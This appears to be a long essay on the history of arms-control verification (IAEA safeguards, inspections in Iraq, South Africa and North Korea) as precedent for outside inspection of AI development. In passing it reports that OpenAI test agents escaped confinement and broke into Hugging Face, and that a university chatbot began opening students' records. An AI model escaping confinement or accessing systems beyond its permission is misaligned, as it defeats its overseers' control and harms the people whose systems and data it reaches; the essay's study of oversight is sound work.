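# Arms-control verification and inspection as precedents for AI development

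## What verification is, and how history can test the claim about secrecy

Arms-control verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement to limit weapons or military activity. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 such agreements since 1713. Some rely on nothing stronger than the parties' own reports, while others let foreign inspectors walk through factories, count missiles and take samples home. Several of the broadest inspection powers date from the years after the discovery of a hidden weapons programme, such as Iraq's in 1991.

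A few companies and governments are building AI systems that some researchers count among the major risks to global security, and much of the work happens out of public view. One argument holds that such secrecy defeats itself because outsiders grow suspicious, find something out, and eventually demand access. The long record of arms control can be used to test this argument, provided the argument's terms are clear.

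### From declaration to response

Suppose a state runs one plant, which enriches uranium for power stations, and has promised to keep the material out of weapons. The state first makes a declaration, a formal account of the plant's design and its stock of forty cylinders of uranium enriched to 4%. Inspectors then come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks peaceful nuclear programmes. The IAEA's *Verification and other safeguards activities* compares their routine work to a bank audit. They check the plant's books against what the state has reported, then go to the store to count the cylinders, weigh them, hold radiation detectors against them and take a few small samples for a laboratory. They leave seals and cameras behind so that nobody can open or move a cylinder unnoticed before the next visit. The agency calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge",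 and it calls the whole system of accounting, monitoring and inspection "safeguards".

The state may still be cheating even if all forty cylinders are in place, because counting what it declared cannot reveal what it left out. Inspectors therefore check whether a declaration is complete as well as correct, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that many financial auditors do the same. Completeness is much harder to check. In the example, an inspector wipes a cloth across a surface in the plant, and the laboratory finds particles of uranium enriched far beyond 4%. Either someone has run the plant in a way the state did not declare, or the particles came from somewhere else. Similarly, IAEA inspectors found man-made uranium particles at three places in Iran that the country had never declared, which they visited in 2019 and 2020. The agency then spent years asking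 for an explanation.

Particles alone do not show whether a state has broken its word. In *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a guide for the US Congress, Woolf (2011) divides a verification regime into treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution. Analysts compare sources to reduce ambiguity, but some always remains. Woolf therefore treats evaluation as an essentially political act, in which leaders decide whether an unclear activity matters and how much risk it carries. Resolution is the response to that judgement. In the uranium example, the agency would first ask the state for an explanation. If the explanation was inadequate, the agency could report the state to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force.

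How much doubt to accept is a political choice. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number came from a seismologist, according to War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*. The numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research and VERTIC, argues that the right standard for verification is not certainty but a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to act on it. Even weak verification can deter cheating, since a cheat can't be sure of going unnoticed.

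### Who looks, and by what right

Disclosure, monitoring and inspection differ in who controls the information. With disclosure, the party itself chooses what to release, as in a treaty declaration or a company's safety report. With monitoring, someone else collects the data, often remotely and with instruments. Inspection sends people to the site. The UNIDIR handbook counts inspectors as one means of monitoring, and the two do overlap, since a camera inside a plant could count as either. The distinction still matters because inspectors have to be let into a site, while a satellite can observe it without permission. States call their own satellites and seismic sensors national technical means, and Woolf notes that the United States and Russia would run theirs even without a treaty to verify.

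Some inspections are routine, but certain treaties also let one party demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site belonging to another. The IAEA can request a special inspection when a state has not provided enough information. Hosts seldom agree to unlimited entry, so negotiators write rules for managed access, which let the host cover a machine or switch off a computer as long as the inspectors can still answer their question. These rules ease the transparency–security trade-off, in which access that proves compliance may also reveal the host's weaknesses to an adversary.

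Hotlines and notification agreements are confidence-building measures, which reduce misunderstanding but do not limit or verify anything. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, places the AI dialogue and incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 in this category. Neither has any means of verification or enforcement.

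The inspector may be a rival state, as when American and Russian teams visited each other's missile bases. It may also be an international body, such as the IAEA or one that the Security Council creates for a single country. AI inspectors have so far mostly been private auditors or evaluators, whose position is much weaker because their rights come from a contract with the client rather than a treaty that binds the host. *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (August, 2026) describes a small case from August's own work as an auditor. A university's chatbot, meant for general questions about the academic calendar, had begun opening students' personal records. The engineers fixed the fault but kept no record of it, since no rule required one, and August learned of it only because the university had chosen to hire her.

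Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI companies, have since offered something closer to residence. In September 2026 their chief executives said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies. *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, 2026) describes the conditions that a group of outside experts set in reply. An assessor with this kind of continuing access is called an embedded evaluator. The invitation came from the companies, which raises the question of what would happen if they withdrew it.

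### What there is to inspect in AI

Developers make a large AI model in a training run. Thousands of specialised chips in a data centre adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well, which typically takes weeks or months. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. A run's compute is the amount of processing it uses, counted in elementary arithmetic operations, or FLOP. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) put the largest runs of that time at roughly 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and discuss agreements that would forbid runs above a compute threshold.

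A large data centre is hard to hide because it uses a great deal of power and gives off a great deal of heat. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) assumes that intelligence agencies probably already know where the large ones are. The work inside is harder to identify. War on the Rocks notes that one cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, which all look alike from outside. Unlike an undeclared uranium plant, whose location is secret, an AI developer's secrets mostly concern what happens inside visible sites.

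A developer can keep secret its models' capabilities, incidents involving them, its training methods, and the weights. Published weights or methods could let a thief or a hostile state copy the system, so even a strict inspector would have reason to protect them. Outsiders have a stronger claim to know about capabilities and incidents, which bear more directly on public danger. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, part of a proposal for a deal between the United States and China, also covers who learns of an experiment or a training run, and how soon. Delay mattered in the summer of 2026, when test agents built by OpenAI escaped confinement and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to August, teams inside the company had seen warning signs for weeks before anyone outside knew.

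Who counts as an outsider is less clear for AI than in the nuclear cases, where the state under inspection is the insider and everyone else is an outsider. Most frontier developers (those at or near the highest current capability) are private companies. A company's own government is an outsider until it gains access, after which a rival government will probably see the two as a single party. Existing inspectorates do not solve this problem. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has 193 member states and deep expertise, but Sofi (2026) observes in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* that it cannot make a company in San Francisco hand over its test results.

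Verification is difficult even when a company is willing. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies seldom make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. Without such claims, an auditor is like an inspector at the uranium plant who has no list of cylinders to check.

### The claim and its rivals

The argument that secrecy leads to inspection has three steps. Secrecy leads to suspicion or exposure, which leads to outside pressure, which leads to lasting access. Access is lasting if inspectors can still get in, and do, after the crisis that brought them has passed. If each step followed from the one before it seven times in ten, all three would happen about one time in three.

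Writers on secrecy tend to defend part of the claim that it leads to suspicion and then to inspection. Jogalekar, in *What Would an AI Treaty Between Countries Look Like?*, recalls that nuclear secrecy failed to confine the technology and bred mutual distrust. That supports the step from secrecy to suspicion, but in his account the distrust led to an arms race, not to inspections. Sarah Kreps, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), worries that a long period of ambiguity before AI matches human abilities across the board will raise the risk of miscalculation, so here too suspicion leads to a bad outcome. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argues against secrecy itself, because it makes losing control of AI more likely and concentrates power. That could be true even if secrecy never led to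 inspections.

Events may not turn out as the claim predicts. Secrecy may succeed, at least until the weapon exists and outsiders have to deal with it. Governments under pressure may also get better at concealment, since a government that learns how others caught it also learns what to hide next time. Wasil and colleagues list likely ways to hide AI development, including underground data centres, disguised cooling and older chips.

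Pressure may also turn into force, which in Iran's case left inspectors knowing less. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites in June 2025. A year later, the Associated Press reported that inspectors had still not examined the damaged facilities and that the IAEA could not say how much enriched uranium Iran held or where it was (*UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities*, 2026).

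Inspectors might also have gained access even if nobody had uncovered anything. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, but according to a US Department of Energy timeline it had already dismantled its weapons, so the decision to disarm preceded the treaty's inspections. Vaynman offers a more general mechanism, in which political upheaval inside a rival state makes its intentions harder to read, and an adversary that had expected only cheating may now think a deal is worth the risk if it includes intrusive monitoring.

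This last rival explanation is the hardest to rule out, because exposure and upheaval can happen at the same time. Timing helps a little to separate them. If exposure led to wider access, the change should come soon afterwards and include the kind of site that had been hidden. If it did not, comparable states that had no scandal should have opened up at about the same time.

### The programmes nobody found

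Historians can study only the secret programmes that somebody discovered, so history provides the least evidence about the step from secrecy to exposure. If twenty states ran secret programmes, eight were discovered, and six of those eight ended in inspection, a historian would see six out of eight and conclude that secrecy usually brings inspectors. The true figure would be six out of twenty. If there had been a hundred programmes, it would be six out of a hundred, but the archives would look the same.

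The later steps can be tested more reliably because they begin with an exposure, but the problem remains. Exposed programmes are unlikely to be a representative sample. Intelligence agencies often watch most closely the countries that would have faced pressure anyway. States also choose whether to accept inspection, and a government that means to cheat has good reason to stay out of a treaty with strong verification.

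Under an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and wider access, the agency can look for undeclared work as well as check what a state has declared. According to IAEA figures, 137 states had both this and a full safeguards agreement in force in 2024. For 75 of them, the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For 61, it could conclude this only about the declared material, because it had not finished evaluating whether there was anything else. This isn't evidence that the 61 are hiding something, but it does show how long even an inspectorate with unusually wide powers takes to conclude that nothing is undeclared. With AI, the gap between checking what is declared and ruling out anything else is probably wider, since an incident that engineers fix and never write down, like the one at August's university, leaves nothing for a later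 investigator to find.

No single kind of evidence avoids all these problems. Case histories are the best guide to motives and the order of events, including who learned what, when they learned it, and what they then demanded, but they cannot show how often a pattern occurs. Data on treaties can show whether intrusive monitoring tends to follow particular conditions, although they leave out failed negotiations, such as the 1963 attempt at a comprehensive test ban. Formal models, which represent governments as players with stated aims and limited information, can establish whether the reasoning is consistent and what it depends on. They cannot establish whether real governments resemble those players.

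Design studies for AI examine what an inspector could check. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concede that many of the ideal technical tools do not yet exist and argue that physical access to data centres can often substitute for them. That leaves open why a government would grant the access. The only direct evidence on that question is the conduct of AI developers and governments in 2025 and 2026. The offers to admit embedded evaluators date from September 2026, so it is too early to say whether the access will last.

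## Iraq: inspections imposed after a hidden programme was found

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq twice a year to check two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store at the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre, near Baghdad. These areas made up not much more than a quarter of the site, according to Thorne's *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992). Meanwhile, scientists were working towards a nuclear weapon at Tuwaitha and elsewhere in Iraq. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (2010) reports that some of this work took place in buildings next to the ones under inspection.

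The inspectors had little chance of finding the hidden programme. Iraq's safeguards agreement in effect confined them to certain points inside declared facilities and gave them hardly any information about the rest of the country. Demetrius Perricos, who led the first inspection after the war, describes the earlier visits in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of conversations recorded by PNNL, an American national laboratory. Inspectors went under heavy escort to two or three facilities. Iraq had built earth banks 30 to 40 metres high to protect against an Israeli attack, and these blocked the inspectors' view of everything else.

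In June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor complex at Tuwaitha that was under IAEA safeguards. Reid Pauly, a political scientist, argues in *Sanctions with Inspectors* that the raid led Iraq to hide its nuclear programme. Saddam Hussein gave the programme more resources and told his scientists to avoid the kind of foreign help that might alert intelligence agencies. Of the enrichment methods they tried, they made the most progress with electromagnetic separation. Its machines, called calutrons, turn uranium into a beam of charged particles and bend the beam with a magnet. Atoms of uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs, are slightly lighter and follow a tighter curve, so they land in a separate collector. Iraq first separated uranium isotopes in January 1986. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of the weapons industries,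 ordered a crash effort to build a bomb in six months.

Outsiders suspected a hidden programme but did not know its scale. The press had speculated for years about secret work at Tuwaitha, and Israeli intelligence began to hear of an enrichment programme only in 1989. These suspicions did not give the IAEA wider access. Inspectors got that access because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed, and they then exposed the programme. This order is the reverse of the one in the argument that secrecy leads to inspection, where exposure comes first.

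### The terms of the ceasefire

On 3 April 1991 the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Iraq had fifteen days to declare all its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and any material or equipment it could use to make a nuclear weapon. It also had to accept their destruction or removal under international supervision, followed by long-term monitoring.

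The Council gave the nuclear work to the IAEA and created the UN Special Commission, or UNSCOM, for the rest. Inspections would start from Iraq's declarations, but UNSCOM could add any location it chose, including nuclear ones. According to Physics Today (1992), the teams in theory had unlimited rights of access to any facility in Iraq. The mandate also mentioned respect for Iraq's sovereignty, and Iraq later used that language to argue that some sites were off limits.

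Very few people held these powers at first. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, set up an Action Team on 15 April with a leader, three senior professionals and two clerical staff. Perricos remembers UNSCOM at that time as three or four people who managed to find a plane. The first team, which had 35 members including bomb-disposal experts, was in Iraq by mid-May. National governments lent UNSCOM almost all of its staff and went on paying them.

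The sanctions on Iraq's exports would end when the Security Council agreed that Iraq had completed every disarmament step. The resolution had no timetable for easing them in return for partial progress. Because the Council's permanent members have a veto, either the United States or Britain could block that agreement on its own.

Iraq accepted the terms on 6 April. Twelve days later it declared that it had no nuclear material usable in weapons, and on 27 April it admitted that it had some. According to Pauly, Kamil had persuaded Saddam that Iraq should declare only what the inspectors already knew about, and told the scientist drafting the nuclear disclosure to do so. Saddam, who expected the inspections to be short, also ordered his officials to secretly destroy the remaining weapons and many of the records.

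### Magnets and documents

At Tuwaitha, the first team found wrecked buildings that had been stripped of equipment. Some seemed to have been damaged further after the bombing, and somebody had scattered debris from elsewhere to cover traces of earlier work. The inspectors also visited Tarmiya, a plant that Iraq said made transformers. Its huge electricity supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets did not fit that description.

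The team took photographs, and back in Vienna a veteran of the Manhattan Project sorted them into two piles. Perricos recalls him explaining that one building was meant to enrich uranium to about 5% and the other to enrich it further, the same arrangement he had known at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Meanwhile, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs, which were calutron magnets, near Tuwaitha as soon as the inspectors had left.

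During the second inspection, in late June, guards kept the team out of a military camp for three days, and the magnets were gone by the time it got in. Inspectors traced the magnets to another camp and arrived without notice. Guards again refused them entry, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles, many carrying the equipment uncovered. Iraqi personnel fired warning shots, according to an account on the website of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

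On 7 July Iraq handed over a list of equipment for three methods of enrichment and for separating plutonium. It also revealed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. As one check on whether the new declaration was complete, inspectors visited the workshops that had made the calutron parts and estimated how many they could have produced. According to a United Nations report on the inspection, the estimate matched the quantity Iraq had declared.

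Inspectors still missed some things. Pauly describes how the scientist Mahdi Obeidi hid the purpose of Iraq's centrifuge laboratory at Rashdiya. His team tore the building down to its frame, removed the topsoil and built an exact replica with no detectable uranium.

In September, intelligence sources directed the sixth team to two buildings in central Baghdad that housed the weapons project's offices, where the Iraqis had carelessly left many documents. When the inspectors tried to leave with the documents, Iraqi officials held the team in the car park from 24 to 28 September while television crews broadcast the standoff. The inspectors kept a progress report on the design of an implosion weapon, and payrolls and organisation charts that showed a large and well-funded programme. Within a month Iraq had acknowledged weapons research and admitted that it built the Al Atheer complex, which it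 had described as a materials centre, to support that research.

Thorne, who took part in the inspections, noticed that Iraq deceived the inspectors on an enormous scale, but cooperated fully on a subject whenever its leadership decided to stop lying about it. Iraqi technicians had developed a special plasma cutter, which the inspectors used to cut up the magnets.

### The biological programme and a defection

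Biological weapons were harder to find because vaccine and animal feed plants can use much of the equipment needed to make them. For four years Iraq denied having had a biological weapons programme. A team that visited 30 biological sites in 1994 found many that UNSCOM had never seen, according to the CBW Events chronology. In such cases UNSCOM gradually stopped checking declarations and began to work more like a criminal investigation, comparing documents, interviews and samples for contradictions.

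By the spring of 1995 UNSCOM had enough evidence to report that Iraq was probably hiding something. Pauly quotes from a recording of Saddam's meeting with senior officials that May. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, wanted to admit to a past programme because France and Russia could not argue for lifting sanctions while such a large gap remained in Iraq's account. Kamil advised against revealing that Iraq had put biological agents into weapons. In July Iraq followed the advice of both men and admitted to the programme, but denied having put agents into weapons.

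On 7 August Kamil fled to Jordan, and within days was talking to UN inspectors and American intelligence officers. He told them about biological warheads for missiles, the crash programme for a nuclear bomb and a network that bought equipment in Europe. Iraqi officials listed everything he knew and compared it with what they had declared. Then they packed documents, videotapes, computer disks and centrifuge parts into boxes, locked them in a henhouse on Kamil's chicken farm, and on 18 August hinted to inspectors to look there. They intended to blame him for all the concealment. The CIA nevertheless judged, in a 2004 retrospective that Pauly uses heavily, that this was a real attempt to disclose what Iraq had hidden, and that major concealment ended in 1995.

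Discoveries in Iraq came from both inspections and outside intelligence, although Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, claimed in December 2002 that they had come from defectors rather than inspections. His claim was partly true of the biological weapons, but UNSCOM's own evidence had forced the July admission a month before Kamil defected. He was wrong about the calutrons, which were identified using inspectors' photographs, overhead reconnaissance and the memory of retired engineers. Intelligence located the nuclear documents, but inspectors still had to enter the site and refuse to give the papers back. Tips could also be wrong. In February 1992 a team looking for an alleged underground reactor found no evidence of nuclear work.

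After Kamil's revelations, Iraq admitted some things that no one at the UN had suspected, such as the extent of its work on biological bombs and spray tanks. Inspectors and Western governments concluded that Iraq told the truth only when caught, so they gave little weight to its later, truthful statements that nothing remained.

### Espionage and the end of UNSCOM

After the defection, UNSCOM began to investigate how Iraq had hidden so much, and it asked to visit more military sites and some of Saddam's palaces. The palaces were large enough to hold weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them. The Special Security Office, which organised the concealment, also protected Saddam, so an inspector who questioned its staff about missing documents could learn how to reach him.

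*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) draws on research by Koblentz to describe a covert campaign to overthrow Saddam. It says the CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. UNSCOM, the UN inspection body, depended on a few governments for staff, equipment and information, which made it hard to keep their interests out. *Observations and Lessons Learned*, written by the staff of UNMOVIC, the body that replaced UNSCOM, is more guarded about espionage but acknowledges a strong perception that UNSCOM was compromised and under American influence. Iraq had protested about this for years and had at one point banned American inspectors.

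The nuclear investigation was meanwhile nearly over. In October 1997 the IAEA reported to the Security Council that it had a coherent picture of the old programme and saw no sign that Iraq had ever produced a nuclear weapon (Dillon 2002, *L'AIEA en Iraq*). Sanctions continued because the Council had also tied their removal to the biological, chemical and missile questions.

On 5 August 1998 Iraq announced that it would stop cooperating with UNSCOM and the IAEA. It backed down on 14 November, after the United States and Britain threatened to attack, and then reversed its decision again. Pauly writes that Saddam expelled the inspectors, but according to an IAEA document reproduced by the Acronym Institute, UNSCOM decided to withdraw its staff, and the IAEA, which relied on UNSCOM for transport and supplies, left as well on 16 December. American and British bombing began the next day. No inspectors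 from UNSCOM or its successor worked in Iraq for almost four years, and during that time Iraq resumed work on prohibited missiles.

### The return of inspectors and the 2003 war

In 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), headed by Blix. Its inspectors were UN employees, which was meant to answer the complaint about divided loyalties. They entered Iraq in November 2002, after the Council passed Resolution 1441 and as American troops were gathering in the region.

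This time Iraq admitted the inspectors. *UN Weapons Inspections in Iraq* (Cortright, Millar and colleagues, 2003) reports that UNMOVIC and the IAEA carried out more than 350 on-site inspections in the first two months, had unfettered access, and found no banned chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The main violation was two types of missile that exceeded the permitted range by about thirty kilometres. Blix later described an almost frantic Iraqi effort to find evidence for his inspectors. Kelley (2023), a former inspector, writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that the IAEA was able to document thoroughly that Iraq had no nuclear programme of any kind.

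The other weapons were harder to account for because Saddam had ordered them destroyed in 1991. Nobody from the UN had watched the destruction, and few records survived. Aziz told him in November 1995 that inspectors now knew of 200 biological bombs and that Iraq would have to prove it had destroyed them. Some of the surviving records were also incriminating. Iraq withheld papers showing what had become of its Scud missile propellant, for example, because they would have confirmed that it had committed a violation by making some of the ingredients itself.

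UNMOVIC's staff concluded that it is often impossible for an inspected country to prove a negative. It was especially hard in 2002 because the US intelligence community's judgement that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons rested, according to Coe and Vaynman, almost entirely on presumption. Iraq had been so good at hiding things that analysts expected to see no direct evidence, so an inspection that found nothing could not count for much.

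The invasion began in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, found that Iraq had no such weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996, but that Saddam planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The inspectors had therefore been right about the weapons, though doubts about Saddam's intentions also had some basis.

Even a complete set of records would probably not have prevented the war, though the missing proof made the case for war easier to argue. Coe and Vaynman think better proof would have prevented it if Iraq had felt able to accept complete transparency, but Pauly collects evidence that the decision to invade did not depend on what inspectors found. President George W. Bush said publicly in April 2002, seven months before inspectors arrived, that he had made up his mind Saddam had to go. In March 2003 he said in private that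 American forces would enter Iraq even if Saddam left.

### Two readings of Iraq's obstruction

Iraq had an obvious reason to obstruct inspectors in 1991, when it had calutrons to hide. Its behaviour after 1995 is more puzzling, since by then it had little left and sanctions were ruining the economy. Pauly found no new evidence in the records captured in 2003 for the popular explanation that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he was still armed, and Coe and Vaynman also reject that explanation.

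Iraq is the first case in Coe and Vaynman's theory of the transparency–security trade-off. They argue that Saddam feared what inspectors would see besides weapons. Full access would have shown the United States that Iraq had disarmed, but it would also have helped it to overthrow him. They cite recordings of his officials discussing whether a particular request from inspectors would endanger the regime, and report that almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved sensitive places such as the palaces and the Special Security Office.

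A threat can change a government's behaviour only if the government believes that complying will end the punishment. Pauly argues that Saddam stopped believing that compliance would end the sanctions. American officials gave him reason to doubt it. In March 1997 the secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said that the United States did not agree with countries that wanted sanctions lifted once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. In October 1998 Congress made the removal of Saddam's government official policy. Rolf Ekéus, who had led UNSCOM, later said that lifting sanctions was politically untenable for the American leadership. Saddam told his advisers that they could have sanctions with or without inspectors.

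The two readings overlap because both depend on American hostility to Saddam. If Washington meant to remove him whatever he did, letting inspectors into his palaces was dangerous and gained him nothing. But the two readings lead to different expectations about where and when Iraq would resist.

Iraq's choice of which sites to close to inspectors supports Coe and Vaynman's explanation. A government that had merely lost hope of sanctions relief would have had no special reason to open a factory but close a palace. But their explanation fits the early years badly. The magnets and the henhouse documents revealed nothing about Saddam's bodyguards, and Iraq hid them because they were evidence of weapons work.

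Pauly's account explains the timing better. Iraq accepted long-term monitoring in November 1993, after two years of refusal, when it hoped this would bring immediate sanctions relief. It broke off cooperation altogether in August 1998, when that hope had gone. If the palaces had been the whole problem, Iraq could have kept letting inspectors into ordinary industrial sites. Pauly's account can also explain why Iraq kept admitting only what others already knew, since any new confession might have been used to prolong the sanctions.

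In a recording from August 1991, Saddam complained to his advisers that he had given the Americans everything and received not even a piece of bread in return. At the time, Iraq was still hiding its biological programme, its centrifuge laboratory and the documents that inspectors would seize in Baghdad a month later. Saddam may have sincerely felt cheated, but his own account of how far he had complied is not reliable.

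Neither reading explains why Saddam let the inspectors in during the winter of 2002. By then he had more reason than ever to fear an American attack and less reason to expect relief, so both readings predict that he would have kept them out. Pauly concedes that his theory fails here. Kelley offers the simpler explanation that Iraq was trying to delay an invasion. An army on the border may have mattered more than either consideration, particularly as Iraq no longer had weapons to conceal.

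The most plausible explanation for Iraq's behaviour changes over time. Until 1995, Iraq was mainly hiding its past weapons work in the hope that sanctions would end quickly. From 1996, the regime's fear of being overthrown explains which sites it closed to inspectors, and its loss of hope that sanctions would end explains why it eventually closed them all.

### Coerced and voluntary openness

Iraq offers only weak support for the idea that discovering a hidden programme leads to lasting access. The inspections lasted seven and a half years, under sanctions and repeated threats of force, and ended when the Security Council's members no longer agreed on what they wanted. They resumed only under the threat of invasion. UNMOVIC's staff doubted that the power to go anywhere at any time would serve as a blueprint for future inspections, because that power came from a military defeat. The longer-lasting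 result was the Additional Protocol, which affected other countries. Mayhew's *Proactive or Reactive* describes the Protocol as a reaction to the discovery in Iraq.

South Africa is a useful comparison because its weapons were also gone before inspectors came to verify them, and it had destroyed most of the records. In 1993 it disclosed the secret programme and invited the IAEA to visit every site connected with it. Kelley, who worked in both countries, recalls that a few people resolved the question of the weapons through cooperative visits. The inspectors had no Security Council mandate, and South Africa was allowed to keep a large stock of highly enriched uranium under ordinary safeguards.

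Missing records therefore cannot fully explain why nobody believed Iraq. Unlike Iraq, South Africa disclosed its secret programme before anyone forced it to, and its politics were changing in ways that gave outsiders a separate reason to trust it. With only one country of each kind to compare, we cannot tell how much each difference mattered.

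## How nuclear safeguards were rebuilt to look for undeclared work

The rules that kept inspectors out of most of Tuwaitha applied in nearly every country that had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons. The treaty, in force since 1970, requires these countries to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Governments then negotiated a standard text, the comprehensive safeguards agreement, which the IAEA still uses. After the discoveries in Iraq, governments changed how the agency applied that agreement, and in 1997 they approved a second agreement to supplement it.

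### What inspectors checked before 1991

Governments negotiating the standard safeguards text expected any state that cheated to take material from a declared plant. *IAEA Safeguards Additional Protocol*, a paper Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT) published in about 2008, says they assumed that few states could afford a separate set of secret plants and that outsiders would easily notice one. Some governments also feared industrial espionage, so the text limited routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" in declared facilities.

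Within those limits, inspectors checked each facility's material balance. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships out 180. It should have 520 left. If inspectors find 518, they have to decide whether measurement error could explain the missing two. This is a good way to catch theft, but it cannot detect uranium that was never recorded.

Before 1991 the IAEA mostly checked whether states' declarations were correct, not whether they were complete. It looked for undeclared production inside declared facilities, particularly research reactors, but did not search elsewhere in the country. The agreement arguably allowed more, since its negotiators had rejected a proposal to confine inspections to the material a state reported and had provided for special inspections.

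In December 1991 Hans Blix told the IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the agency, that inspectors could not search a whole country blindly and had to know where to look. He wanted the agency to make better use of what it already knew and to consider outside information, including from national intelligence services. He accepted that a government might supply information for its own ends, but thought refusing such information altogether would be a worse mistake. In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the agency's right to make sure that all of a state's nuclear material was under safeguards. DFAT notes that Board members also said that year that special inspections should happen only on "rare occasions".

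### South Africa opens its records

The first test of completeness began in September 1991, when IAEA member states asked Blix to verify that South Africa's list of nuclear installations and material left nothing out. South Africa had run an enrichment plant at Valindaba without safeguards from the late 1970s until 1990. Inspectors could weigh the enriched uranium that South Africa now declared, but they also needed to know how much the country had ever made.

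The inspectors used the South African plant's operating history to account for its uranium-235. A kilogram of natural uranium contains about seven grams of uranium-235, and enrichment only redistributes those atoms. The uranium-235 that entered the plant should therefore equal the amount in its products and waste. South African officials handed over years of operating records and helped the inspectors check the figures. The first calculations did not balance, which could have meant that some bomb material was missing. After more work, the agency concluded in 1993 that the difference was within the uncertainty expected of such old data.

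For most of this time, the government had not told the inspectors that it had built nuclear weapons, which President F. W. de Klerk announced only in March 1993. Its uranium declaration could still have been complete before then, because the safeguards agreement requires a state to list its material but not to explain how it had used that material.

In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted South African preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert, and the United States confirmed the finding. South Africa abandoned the test under pressure from several governments, but it kept inspectors out of Valindaba for another fourteen years, until the Cold War and white minority rule were both ending. In Romania, the government that followed the 1989 revolution told the IAEA that the old regime had secretly separated a small amount of plutonium in 1985. In both countries, political change explains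 the timing of the disclosure better than exposure does.

### North Korea and the demand for a special inspection

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but delayed its safeguards agreement until 1992. In its first declaration, it said it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and obtained about 90 grams from damaged fuel rods. PNNL notes that the declaration raised questions about how much plutonium North Korea had separated and about facilities the IAEA had not known about.

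Inspectors took samples at the reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, where North Korea had dissolved used reactor fuel to extract the plutonium. Plutonium-241 slowly decays into americium. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then builds up again, so the ratio between the two shows roughly when the last reprocessing took place. The samples pointed to at least three rounds of reprocessing between 1989 and 1991. The plutonium that North Korea presented also did not match the waste that supposedly came from the same batch.

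To find out how much plutonium was missing, the IAEA wanted to sample more of the waste. American satellite images showed two undeclared sites at Yongbyon that might hold it, and signs that North Korea had tried to disguise them. North Korea refused to let inspectors in and said the sites were military. In February 1993 the agency showed the images to its Board in a closed meeting. The Board decided, without a vote, that access to both sites was "essential and urgent". When DFAT published its paper about fifteen years later, this was still the only time the agency had sought a special inspection to investigate a suspected undeclared activity.

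North Korea announced on 12 March 1993 that it would leave the NPT, twelve days before de Klerk's announcement about South Africa's weapons. The two countries had signed essentially the same safeguards agreement and faced the same question about their past production, but only South Africa had decided to give up its weapons.

The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council on 1 April. Withdrawal from the NPT takes three months, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect, after talks with the United States. It then claimed a special status under which it could choose which inspections to allow.

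In the spring of 1994, North Korea began unloading about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon. Inspectors asked it to set some aside, because measuring them could show whether they were the reactor's original fuel. If they were not, North Korea might have used an earlier load to make plutonium. It unloaded the rods in a way that destroyed most of this evidence. The United States drew up plans to bomb Yongbyon, but former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June and negotiations resumed.

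Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its reactor and reprocessing plant, and IAEA inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze. In return, the United States promised to arrange two power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material, and to arrange fuel oil deliveries until the first reactor was running. North Korea did not have to let the IAEA establish whether its original declaration was complete, the question that had caused the crisis, until a large part of the reactor project was finished.

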